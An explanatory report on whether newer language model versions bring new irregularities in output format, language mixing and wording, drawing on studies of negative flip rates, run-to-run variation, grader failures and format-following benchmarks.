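# Whether more capable versions of a language model bring new irregularities in formatting and language

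## What can change when a model is replaced by a newer version

The Decoder reported in *Anthropic ships Claude Opus 4.8 as a "modest but tangible improvement"* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming tasks, up from 64.3 percent for Opus 4.7. But in *Better Models* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher found that Opus 4.8, unlike older Claude models, sometimes added invented fields to an otherwise correct request to edit a file, which made the editing tool reject it.

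Do versions with higher scores also tend to break an expected format, mix languages, repeat odd phrases or write less readably, and if so, is the gain in capability the reason? Capability here means how well a model does on tasks with a checkable result, usually measured as an average score. An output irregularity is an unwanted feature of an answer's layout, language or wording, as distinct from a wrong answer.

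### Version updates, pointers and retirement

A version update replaces one released model with a newer one, usually from the same family. Businesses mostly use models through an API, which lets their own software send requests, and each request names a model. A dated name such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 refers to one release. Other names are pointers that the developer can switch to a different model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company changed the model behind the name chat-latest, which follows the model in ChatGPT, on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. An application that used this name therefore changed models four times in five months without any change to its code. OpenAI advises business customers to use other names for production work.

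Customers can't always tell from a name whether it refers to one fixed model or is a pointer, which the developer can move to a newer model, so they have to look it up. When DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its model V3.1, it moved the existing names deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner to two modes of the new model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* explains that claude-sonnet-5-5 is the full name of a model, even though it has no date, while Claude Haiku 4.5 has both a dated name and a short alias.

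The usual precaution is pinning, or fixing an application to one dated model version so that updates do not reach it unannounced, but this only postpones the update. OpenAI will shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07 on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name, and recommends gpt-6.1-sol instead. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, but preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. Behavior can also change without a new version. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

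Some changes in the form of a model's output are deliberate. In Claude Sonnet 5.5, longer notes that the model writes between tool uses arrive in a different part of the response, which is empty by default. Anthropic points out that this causes no request to fail, but an interface that used to show those notes stops showing them. Customers upgrading from much older versions also have to allow for differences in how the model escapes special characters, and for line breaks that it now keeps at the end of a text field. Customers can prepare for these changes by reading the guide, because they are announced in advance, which irregularities are not.

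### How developers train a model

A new version's training can differ from the old one's at any stage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. It learns languages, facts and how most kinds of document are formatted, but it can only continue text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to respond like an assistant by training it on example requests and answers, some written by people and some by models.

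Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs. The model answers a request several times, a reward signal scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The score can come from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would choose, and that prediction serves as the reward. Because people respond to tone and layout as well as substance, the reward reflects all three. The score can also come from a check, in which a program compares the final number with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests. Such a check typically scores only the result, not the style of the answer or the language of the intermediate steps, unless the developer adds a score for those.

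A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before its final answer. This training is largely reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Users often do not see the steps, and what they do see can depend on the version. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returns a summary of its reasoning by default when a customer switches reasoning on, whereas Sonnet 5.5 reasons by default and returns no text from that reasoning.

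Developers sometimes build a new version by training an older one further. DeepSeek made V3.1 by continuing the pretraining of V3 on another 840 billion tokens and then training it to use tools. Outputs from one training stage can also become training data for another. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why the company's models kept putting goblins into their metaphors, describes a loop in which answers from reinforcement learning went into the examples for supervised fine-tuning. In this way, a habit can persist after the reward that produced it is gone.

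### Layout, language and wording

A law office might have a model read leases and return a JSON record for each one, which is a short text with named fields that another program can read. A new version would introduce a layout irregularity if it wrote "Here is the record you asked for" above the record, or put the tenant's name between the asterisks that mark bold type in Markdown, a simple formatting notation. Every fact may be right, but the program still cannot read the file. Ronacher described the same kind of irregularity. In the rejected requests he inspected, the text to insert was correct to the byte, but there was a stray field at the end with a name such as "requireUnique" or "matchCase".

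Whether a formatting mark counts as stray depends partly on the version's defaults. According to a passage from OpenAI's guide, reproduced in the company's developer forum post *FYI*, GPT-5 by default does not use Markdown in its final answers when software calls it through the API. An office that switched to GPT-5 from a model that uses Markdown by default would lose its headings, and asterisks would appear if it switched the other way.

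A model can also mix human languages, either in its answer or only in its chain of thought. For example, an English summary of an English lease might contain the sentence "The tenant must 通知 the landlord in writing", where the Chinese word means "notify". Such mixing is common enough that DeepSeek (2025) listed "fewer CN/EN mix-ups" first among the improvements in V3.1-Terminus, the update that followed V3.1.

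Irregular wording includes prose that is hard to read and verbal tics, which are words or phrases that a model uses far more often than the context calls for. Nobody would object if the office's new version called the rent clause "the beating heart of the agreement" in one summary, but it would be a fault if all forty summaries did. Wording is therefore the hardest of these irregularities to catch in testing, because each answer may be fine on its own. A program stops at the first broken record and a reader notices a Chinese word at once, but somebody has to count phrases across many answers to find a tic.

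### Inconsistency between runs, prompts and versions

"Inconsistent" can mean that results differ when the same model repeats a task, when a user rewords the prompt without changing the task, or when two versions of a model receive the same prompt. Repeated runs can differ because the model computes a probability for every candidate for the next token, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely candidate. Repeatability is the extent to which one model gives the same result despite this randomness.

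In Ronacher's case, a fresh request to edit a file never produced the invented fields. They appeared in about 20 percent of attempts when Opus 4.8 continued one particular user's long working session. Removing the earlier reasoning from the session halved that rate. A tester who tried a few short prompts on both versions would have found no difference.

Variation between runs can also look like a difference between versions. If the old and new versions would each answer a question correctly in nine runs out of ten, a single run of each has a 9 percent chance (0.9 × 0.1) of showing a right answer followed by a wrong one, even though the update changed nothing. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, dealt with this variation by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always chose the most likely token. This was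 possible because they studied models that anyone can download. OpenAI does not accept a custom temperature for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic does not accept one for Claude Sonnet 5.5. For such models, the practical alternative is to run each task many times.

Giving two versions the same prompt can put the newer one at a disadvantage, because the prompt was usually written for the older one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that instructions carried over from earlier models can lead to "overly mechanical answers". A drop in quality after an update may therefore come from a mismatch between the prompt and the new version, which rewriting the prompt could fix.

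### What an average score hides

Imagine a test of 1,000 questions about contracts. The old version answers 800 correctly and the new one 850, an improvement of five percentage points. The two totals leave open which questions each version got right. One possibility is this:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 752 | 48 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 98 | 102 | 200 |
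| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The new version gained 98 questions and lost 48, and the average reports only the difference of 50. Each of the 48 is a negative flip: an item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, call the gained items positive flips. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct items that the new version gets wrong:

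NFR = P(new wrong | old right) = 48 / 800 = 6 percent.

The rate depends on the denominator, since the same 48 questions are only 4.8 percent of the whole test. Readers can also infer very little about the size of the loss from the average. With scores of 80 and 85 percent, the new version could have gained 50 questions and lost none, or gained all 200 that the old version missed and lost 150 others. The negative flip rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to 18.75 percent.

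The figures in the example are close to a real case. Sheng and Lu compared Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and found that the newer release was 19.6 percentage points more accurate on a set of mathematics problems. But it failed on 152 of the 2,510 problems that the older one had solved (6.1 percent). The measure comes from image recognition, and *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists language model updates among its current uses.

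Negative flips are changes from a right answer to a wrong one, so they reflect irregularities of form only where the grading depends on form. Sheng and Lu's grading program for these problems looked for a final answer in a marked box and, if it found none, took the last number in the text. Under such a rule, a correct answer that a new version spelled out in words could count as a negative flip, but a verbal tic would not be detected.

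### Three claims that need different evidence

The weakest claim is that updates come with new irregularities. Testing it requires running the same tasks on both versions and counting the irregularities that disappeared as well as those that appeared. Even for Opus 4.8, it is not obvious whether irregularities increased or decreased. A customer quoted on Anthropic's release page, *Claude Opus 4.8*, reports that the new version fixed problems with tool calls that had appeared in Opus 4.7. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, but the customer's report need not conflict with Ronacher's finding, since a version can improve with one tool and get worse with another.

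Comparing a model with its predecessor cannot show that capability training causes the irregularities, because many things change between two releases. Showing that would take experiments that vary the training and hold the rest fixed, or an investigation by the developer. Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models in something like Claude Code, its own programming tool, which silently discards unknown fields, so a stray field would not have reduced the model's reward. This is a guess, because Anthropic keeps its training private. If he is right, the fault comes from a lenient training environment rather than from greater capability. The models for Codex, OpenAI's rival tool, did not show the problem in his tests, which is consistent with this explanation.

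The strongest claim is that developers cannot remove irregularities without losing capability. One good counterexample would refute it for a particular irregularity. Ronacher has a partial counterexample. In his runs, the invented fields disappeared when he switched on Anthropic's strict mode, without any change to the model. Strict mode appears to be a form of constrained decoding, which restricts a model's output to a given format. However, he did not measure whether the edits remained as good, and strict mode limits how complex a tool's specification may be.

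V3.1-Terminus is a second candidate, since DeepSeek set out to reduce language mixing in the model itself. Nine of the twelve test scores that DeepSeek published for the update rose. The rating on Codeforces, a programming contest, fell from 2091 to 2046, and the score on a Chinese test of web search fell from 49.2 to 45.0. DeepSeek did not publish a count of mixed-language answers with these scores, and it changed the search agent's tools in the same update, so the scores don't show whether the language fix lowered performance, or by how much.

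## Comparing old and new versions on the same tasks

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) studied negative flips in image classifiers, where a new version makes mistakes on images that the previous version got right. Their example was a photo manager that mislabels old pictures after an update. They trained ResNet-152 twice on the same images, changing only the random values from which training starts. Both copies labeled 78.3 percent of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4 percent of the images. Because the scores were equal, gains and losses cancel, so replacing one copy with the other would cause negative flips on about 5.2 percent of the images with no improvement in overall accuracy. Moving from AlexNet, a much weaker network, to ResNet-152 caused negative flips on only 3 percent, although AlexNet also had fewer correct answers to lose.

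Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same thing in language. They trained BERT, an early language model, to classify sentences, then replaced it with other models. On one task, a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points but caused flips on 2.82 percent of the items, about eight times the gain. As a control, they retrained the old BERT with a different random seed, which caused nearly as many flips, on 2.32 percent of the same items.

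Both groups report flips as a share of all test items. Yan's flips were 5.2 percent of all images, or 6.6 percent of the images that the first copy got right.

These experiments show that retraining alone changes which items a model gets wrong, so a flip after an update is not evidence that the improvement caused it. Most later comparisons don't measure this effect of retraining. Developers can also reduce flips. Yan and colleagues trained a new network to imitate the old one, giving extra weight to images the old one had labeled correctly. Flips fell from 6.44 to 2.35 percent of images, while the error rate stayed at about 30 percent.

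### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known comparison of chatbot versions is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), who gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same prompts on eight tasks. For the programming task, they took 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a programming exercise site, asked for "the code only", and sent each answer unchanged to the site's automatic judge. GPT-4's share of accepted answers fell from 52 percent in March to 10 percent in June.

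The June version had wrapped its code in the Markdown marks that make a chat window display text as code. Python cannot run those marks, so the judge rejected the whole answer. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that was not code, the result reversed:

| Accepted answers | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
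| After removing non-code text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

GPT-4's code apparently improved while its layout got worse. The newer version solved nine more of the 50 problems, too few to measure the improvement precisely, but the change in layout is clear. The March version of GPT-3.5 already had this irregularity, and stray text lowered its score by 24 points.

The first version of the paper did not include the second row of this table, and many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less able. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that the paper showed a change in behavior but no loss of capability. A model can have an ability and not display it for a particular prompt. Developers regularly fine-tune their models, which can change how a model responds without changing its underlying abilities much. The later figures for code support Narayanan and Kapoor's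 argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the paper's arithmetic test is harder to judge. Chen and colleagues had asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime, at first using only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite", so both seemed to be guessing. Chen and colleagues then used 500 primes and 500 composites, and accuracy still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. The results may disagree because Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with small factors, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, many of which are even and therefore easy. The June version had also largely stopped writing out its steps when asked to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without a request for steps, the March version scored only 59.6 percent and the June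 version 51.0, so most of the drop coincided with the June version ignoring that request. A user who kept the old prompt still got fewer right answers, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behavior can feel much the same in practice as a loss of capability.

The same update that broke one format seems to have fixed another, so it is hard to say whether GPT-4's formatting as a whole got better or worse. In one of the eight tasks, GPT-4 searched Wikipedia in several steps through a program called an agent, which could read a reply only if the reply named an action in a fixed layout. GPT-4's score on this task rose from 1.2 percent in March to 37.8 percent in June. In the example Chen and colleagues print, the March version found the right answer but did not use the layout, so the agent reported an error.

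### Flip rates in small downloadable models

Sheng and Lu covered more updates, though of much smaller models, with between 7 and 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The six updates raised average accuracy across six benchmarks by 4 points (Qwen2.5 to Qwen3), 6 (Llama 3 to 3.1), 7 (Mistral v0.2 to v0.3), 9 (Qwen2 to Qwen2.5), 20 (Gemma 1.1 to 2) and 29 (Llama 2 to 3). The benchmarks are two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), two of mathematics problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH) and two of short programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP).

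Sheng and Lu give flip rates for every update except Llama 2 to 3, which they treat as a special case because the old model was so much weaker. Each cell below gives the accuracy gain in percentage points, then the negative flip rate.

| | Qwen2.5→3 | Llama 3→3.1 | Mistral v0.2→v0.3 | Qwen2→2.5 | Gemma 1.1→2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | +2.1 / 29.3% | −0.6 / 29.1% | +1.8 / 28.3% | +8.2 / 27.4% | +14.2 / 24.7% |
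| GPQA | +4.5 / 41.5% | +1.1 / 29.4% | +1.3 / 30.2% | +2.5 / 44.9% | +7.6 / 47.2% |
| GSM8K | +3.1 / 2.6% | +4.8 / 8.1% | +12.7 / 23.6% | +9.2 / 4.2% | +35.6 / 4.9% |
| MATH | +7.5 / 5.2% | +23.6 / 20.0% | +1.8 / 55.2% | +19.6 / 6.1% | +32.0 / 17.7% |
| HumanEval | +1.2 / 12.0% | +6.1 / 19.8% | +13.0 / 23.3% | +6.1 / 10.4% | +18.3 / 25.4% |
| MBPP | +2.8 / 13.5% | +2.2 / 10.1% | +9.4 / 14.0% | +8.5 / 11.7% | +15.0 / 12.9% |

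Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 cells, and there were negative flips in all of them. The size of the gain does not predict the flip rate. Gemma improved the most on every benchmark, yet it had the lowest flip rate on MMLU-Pro and the highest on GPQA and HumanEval. The kind of task and the old version's ability seem to matter more. Qwen2.5 had solved nearly all of GSM8K, and Qwen3 failed only 2.6 percent of the problems Qwen2.5 had solved. Mistral v0.2 had solved only 449 MATH problems, and v0.3 failed 248 of them.

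Some of these rates are weak evidence about the updates. GPQA questions have four options, and the models scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. If two models guess independently, the second misses 75 percent of the questions the first got right. The GPQA flip rates of 29 to 47 percent may therefore reflect a good deal of guessing. Each HumanEval rate is based on only 10 to 17 flips.

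Layout cannot explain the multiple-choice flips, because Sheng and Lu scored those questions by taking the option letter to which the model gave the highest probability, without reading the model's text. When a quarter or more of the correct answers on MMLU-Pro become wrong, the models have therefore chosen different options.

Sheng and Lu tested whether negative flips, the items that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, were the ones on which the old version had been least confident. They compared flipped items with items that stayed correct. On MMLU-Pro, the old version had been less confident about the flipped item in 74 to 84 percent of pairs, depending on the update, but in only 30 percent for the update from Llama 2 to 3. The range was 55 to 70 percent on MATH and 44 to 64 percent on HumanEval, where 50 percent would be chance. Negative flips are therefore only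 partly the items the old version found hardest. A customer can't find them by looking for low-confidence answers, which complicates schemes that send risky items back to the old model.

### Updates to a model that grades search results

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) covers both commercial and small models. Companies and researchers who test search engines increasingly ask a language model to grade how relevant a passage is to a query, on a scale from 0 to 3. Yu and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model. They counted a regression when the old version's grade matched the human's and the new version's did not. The figures below are for test collections from 2019 and 2020 and a prompt called UMBRELA, which asks directly for a grade. Agreement is the share of passages on which the model's grade matched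 the human's.

| Update | Regressions | Agreement, 2019 | Agreement, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini → GPT-5 Mini | 28.0% | 55.8% → 35.6% | 60.3% → 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3-8B | 22.6% | 58.1% → 42.8% | 59.5% → 48.8% |
| Llama 3 → 3.1 (8B) | 6.7% | 23.0% → 35.9% | 23.8% → 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 → 3.5 Flash Lite | 5.7% | 46.8% → 54.1% | 58.8% → 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 → 3.5 Flash | 4.8% | 42.7% → 47.6% | 44.2% → 53.3% |
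| Gemini 3.7 → 3.8 Flash | 2.3% | 45.0% → 46.7% | 51.6% → 51.2% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable with Sheng and Lu's, which look much higher, because the denominators differ. Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0 percent for GPT-5 Mini as a share of the older model's correct judgments, which can't be right because 28 percent of a score of 56 to 60 percent is at most 17 points, and agreement fell by 20 to 22 points. The rates must be shares of all graded passages. On that reading, GPT-5 Mini misjudged about half of the passages that GPT-4o Mini had judged correctly. Llama 3.1 misjudged between 28 and 29 percent of those that Llama 3 had judged correctly, close to the 29.1 percent that Sheng and Lu found for the same update on MMLU-Pro.

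The paper also covers customers who go back to an older model to save money. Going from Llama 3.1 back to Llama 3 loses 21.8 percent of the judgments, against 6.7 percent in the other direction. Undoing an update therefore causes negative flips of its own. The judgments that a downgrade loses are the ones that the upgrade gained, so the gap between the two rates, about 15 points, is just the difference in agreement.

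In the Gemini Flash family, regressions declined over successive releases and reached 2.3 percent with version 3.8. Yu and colleagues suggest that the grading behavior settled as Google refined one underlying model. But Google released versions 3.5 to 3.8 between May and September 2026, so each step was probably small and left little room for regressions. The last step barely changed agreement with humans. The other families were less stable. A second prompt, called EXAM, has the model rate how well a passage answers a list of questions and then computes a grade. With this prompt, Qwen's agreement on the 2019 collection fell from 47.9 to 15.2 percent with Qwen3 and rose to 56.4 percent with Qwen3.5.

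Early Llama versions often failed to produce a valid score under EXAM. Llama 2 agreed with the human grade on 7.6 percent of the 2019 passages, Llama 3 on 14.1 percent and Llama 3.1 on 31.1 percent. Better formatting probably explains part of that rise, but Yu and colleagues do not separate it from better grading. Invalid scores also make later updates look safer than they are, because an update can't make a correct grade wrong if the earlier version gave no readable grade.

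To find out why newer versions failed, Yu and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to read both versions' reasoning in Gemini Flash regressions and classify the main fault. A broken score format accounted for 225 of 4,933 cases (4.6 percent) under UMBRELA and none of 6,854 under EXAM. The most common fault under UMBRELA was giving too much weight to one detail of the passage. In 18.3 percent of the EXAM cases, the final score contradicted the model's own sound reasoning. A user might call that erratic, but it is a wrong answer rather than a formatting irregularity. These shares are approximate because the classifier was one of the models under study and the researchers checked only 50 of its classifications by hand. Even so, formatting faults would have to be many times more common to explain most of the regressions.

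### Flips that happen by chance

Because results vary between runs, even a rerun of the same model produces negative flips. For a whole test, let pᵢ be the probability that the model gets question i right. The negative flip rate to expect from two runs of the same model is

expected rate = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ pᵢ.

The average score does not determine this rate. A model that always gets the same 75 of 100 questions right has an expected rate of zero, while a model with a 75 percent chance of getting each question right has the same average score but an expected rate of 25 percent. Anyone who compares two versions only once therefore needs to know how much the old version's answers vary from run to run.

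Chen and colleagues measured how much answers varied between runs of the same version for one task, an opinion survey. GPT-3.5 answered 27 percent of the questions differently in June than in March. Running the March version twice changed 2.8 percent of the answers, and running the June version twice changed 7.0 percent, so most of the difference between March and June came from the change in version.

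*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the noise in a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the model answering differently each time. Giving both versions the same questions removes much of the first part, because similar models tend to do well or badly on the same questions. Reducing the second part requires repeated runs.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrowed a method for this from clinical psychology, where therapists use a "reliable change index" to tell patients who have improved from patients whose test scores merely vary. Cacioli put 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions to each version ten times. The share of correct answers in the ten runs estimates p for that question. Splitting the runs into two halves and comparing them indicates how much the share varies by chance, which gives a standard error for the difference between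 versions. The index for a question is

RCI = (p_new − p_old) / standard error of the difference,

and a value beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as a reliable change. For the update from Llama 3 to 3.1 the standard error was 0.085, so p had to move by more than 0.167, which with ten runs means at least two answers.

Qwen3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen2.5 in this test. It was reliably better on 15.3 percent of the questions and reliably worse on 12.7 percent. Among the questions that changed, the median change was 0.9, roughly the difference between almost always right and almost always wrong. Rerunning an unchanged model would rarely produce a change that large.

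For the Llama update, Cacioli also compared the index with the usual procedure of running each version once at temperature zero. The single runs differed on 329 questions, but the ten runs showed no reliable change on 83 of these (25 percent). The single runs also missed 179 (42 percent) of the 425 questions on which the ten runs did show a reliable change. Setting the temperature to zero, as Sheng and Lu did, makes a result reproducible but does not remove this problem. A tiny shift in probability can change the answer if two options are nearly tied, and a large shift can go unnoticed if the same option remains the most likely.

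One weakness of the index is that it uses the same standard error for all questions, including the many that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. If both versions get a question right half the time, two sets of ten runs will differ by two or more answers about half the time, and the index will count that as a reliable change. Some of the 425 changes in Llama may therefore be due to chance. Cacioli also checked the results by shuffling the version labels, and the 254 questions on which Qwen got worse did not exceed the shuffled threshold of 299. But that is about the threshold one would get if a coin toss decided whether each of Qwen's 560 changed questions got better or worse. The check therefore seems to show only that losses did not outnumber gains, and it leaves open whether the losses were real. The size of the changes is better evidence that the losses were real.

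Running each item many times removes most of this doubt. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran 900 items 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted an item as changed only if the difference was statistically significant and at least 20 percentage points. When they shuffled the individual runs between versions, no items met these criteria. With the real labels, some items improved and others worsened in all nine comparisons, which covered three tests each for GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 to Sol, and GPT-5.4 to Sol. Between 4.4 and 15 percent of items worsened, depending on the comparison. Xu and Wu had chosen tests on which these models' results vary, so a typical workload would probably show less change.

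They then drew one run per version at random, as a hurried customer might, and found 175 cases where the old version was right and the new one was wrong. The full data confirmed about half of these (87) as real losses. In 26 cases the versions were practically equal, in 8 the new version was better, and 54 remained uncertain.

Repeated attempts also make the results on individual questions informative. *AI is ready, but are the students* (2026) compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 on 26 physics questions about graphs of motion, with many attempts at each. The average score rose from 43 to 84 percent, and GPT-5 answered 15 questions correctly every time. On one question, however, the score fell from 81.6 to 40 percent, apparently because GPT-5 misread the graphs offered as answer choices.

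### Correct answers that a grader cannot read

Repeated runs do not help if the grader makes the same mistake every time. Many tests require the model to finish with a set phrase, which a program then searches for. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, checked how often this method fails with 36 downloadable models on 15 tasks. The models had to end with "Final answer:" and the answer. For comparison, another language model judged whether each answer was correct regardless of its form, and it agreed with human raters 97.5 percent of the time.

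On open mathematics problems, the search program scored Llama-3 70B 30.4 points too low, with 29.0 of those points due to answers it could not find. It scored Llama-3 8B only 5.4 points too low. Comparing the two with this grader would understate the larger model's advantage by 25 points and record many correct answers as negative flips. The error can also be larger for a smaller model. When the task was to find an answer in a given passage, unreadable answers lowered Llama-3 1B's score by 18.1 points and the 70B model's by 0.1. These models differ in size and are not successive versions, but the same problem would arise if a new version changed the layout of its answers.

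One remedy is to grade every answer twice, before and after cleaning up its formatting. Xu and Wu did this with IFBench, a set of 300 requests with constraints that a program can check. The strict score comes from checking the raw answer, and the loose score comes from checking it again after removing some surface formatting. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by only 0.04, so nearly all of the loss was due to formatting. Such a loss still matters to customers whose software reads the output directly, as it did to anyone who ran GPT-4's code in June 2023.

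Answers that failed only the strict check made up 6.3 percent of answers for GPT-5.4, 5.1 percent for GPT-5.5 and 9.0 percent for Sol. The share fell with GPT-5.5, which scored 7.3 points higher on hard mathematics than GPT-5.4, and rose with Sol, which scored 4.1 points lower than GPT-5.5. The score on knowledge questions rose both times. On those questions, the share of answers that the grading program could not read went from 1.0 to 1.5 percent and then to 1.2 percent. On the mathematics problems, it fell from 0.5 percent to zero. Formatting and capability did not move together in these updates, but two updates from one company are too few to establish a general rule.

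## Tests of whether stronger models follow format instructions

Tests of format-following give a model instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, a number of bullet points, a required language or valid JSON. IFEval, a widely used test, has 541 prompts with one to three such instructions each. These checks don't depend on whether the answer is right, so researchers can score format and correctness separately.

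*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models follow format instructions using MathIF, which adds such instructions to mathematics problems. Suppose a prompt asks for the yearly cost of an office at $1,200 a month, in exactly three bullet points, with no commas and with the closing words "Any other questions?" A model replies with three bullet points, the answer "$14,400" and the closing words. The answer is correct, but its comma breaks one of the three instructions. MathIF's soft score is the share of instructions the model followed, here 2/3. The hard score is 1 if the model followed all of them and 0 otherwise, so here it is 0. A reply that followed all three instructions but gave the wrong answer, "$14000", would get a hard score of 1 and be marked incorrect.

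Hard scores, which require a model to follow every instruction, drop quickly as instructions are added. A model that follows each instruction 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, follows all three of a set 73 percent of the time (0.9³). *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reviews earlier tests and finds that models had difficulty following combined instructions in all of them. In one test of tool use, no model completed more than 20 percent of the tasks when it had to obey every constraint.

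### Reasoning and format in the 2025 experiments

MathIF has 420 prompts, with math problems that range from primary school to competition level. Fu and colleagues tested 23 downloadable models on it. The best, Qwen3-14B, followed every instruction on 50.7 percent of the prompts. The instructions also reduced its accuracy on the math problems, from 71.4 percent without them to 64.3 percent with them.

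Among the 23 models that Fu and colleagues compared, those that solved more problems also tended to obey more instructions. The correlation between the hard score and the share of problems solved when given no instructions is about 0.77. The Qwen3 models, for example, did well on both, and some small models specialized in mathematics did poorly on both. These results are evidence against the paper's conclusion that models which reason better are often harder to control.

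The evidence for a trade-off comes mainly from an experiment by Fu and colleagues, who trained four Qwen2.5 models on mathematics in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on solutions by a stronger reasoning model, the same fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning alone. The hard score fell in all twelve cases. For Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning plus reinforcement learning raised the average mathematics score from 13.6 to 32.8 percent and cut the hard score from 16.0 to 7.6 percent. The other three models lost at most 2.1 points, or nine of the 420 prompts. All four models started with low hard scores, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that follow instructions well.

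The proposed explanation is length. A long chain of thought puts more text between the instruction and the answer, and the model may lose track of the instruction. To test this, Fu and colleagues made a small model keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop. The more often they did so, the fewer instructions it obeyed. They also trained this model with different limits on the length of its responses:

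| Limit in training | Average mathematics score | Prompts with all instructions obeyed (of 420) |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 36.1% | 72 |
| 1,000 tokens | 28.7% | 80 |
| 2,000 tokens | 36.3% | 69 |
| 4,000 tokens | 40.0% | 71 |
| 8,000 tokens | 39.8% | 60 |

With the 4,000-token limit, the model got better at mathematics and followed the format instructions on only one fewer prompt. Doubling the limit made it fail on eleven more prompts and did not improve its mathematics further. In this case, the developer could have kept most of the gain in capability without the larger loss in format-following.

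To improve compliance, Fu and colleagues repeated the instruction just before the answer. Qwen3-32B's hard score rose from 43.8 to 59.3 percent, but its share of correct answers fell from 70.0 to 63.8 percent. For a weaker model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, the share of correct answers fell from 51.9 to 30.0 percent.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested the effect of reasoning without training the models further. They gave each model the same prompts twice, once asking for an answer and once asking it to reason step by step first. The models ranged from a Llama with one billion parameters to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On IFEval, reasoning lowered the share of instructions followed for 13 of 14 models, typically by about six points. Llama 3 8B had the largest drop, from 75.2 to 59.0 percent, while Mixtral gained 3.4 points. On ComplexBench, which has 1,150 more complicated prompts,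 all the models did worse with reasoning, although DeepSeek-V3 lost only 0.1 points.

Li and colleagues then read the responses to more than 1,500 prompts. Reasoning often led models to break simple, easily forgotten instructions, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, or to add a helpful explanation to a reply that was supposed to contain only a quotation. But it also helped them produce valid JSON and other markup, which matters more than the average drop to an office that needs machine-readable records.

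Li and colleagues also measured attention, which is the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it computes the next one. After reasoning, models usually gave less weight to the words of the instructions, and the drop was larger on prompts where reasoning had hurt instruction following. This fits the explanation that reasoning draws attention away from the instructions. But they found no meaningful correlation between reasoning length and how well models followed instructions, which is hard to reconcile with Fu's results.

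Researchers tried four remedies for the drop in instruction-following that reasoning can cause: showing the model corrected examples, having it review its own answer, letting it decide whether to reason, and training a separate classifier to make that decision. Self-review raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's IFEval score to 92.1 percent, above the 90.6 percent it scored without reasoning, but lowered most models' scores on ComplexBench. The classifier worked most consistently and brought Llama 3 8B back up to 69.7 percent. However, it has to be trained for each model, so a customer would probably need a new one after every update.

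Asking an ordinary model to reason is also different from training one to do so. Li and colleagues compared two pairs of that kind, and the differences were small:

| Instructions obeyed | IFEval | ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without → with its reasoning mode | 90.6% → 90.2% | 69.8% → 69.0% |
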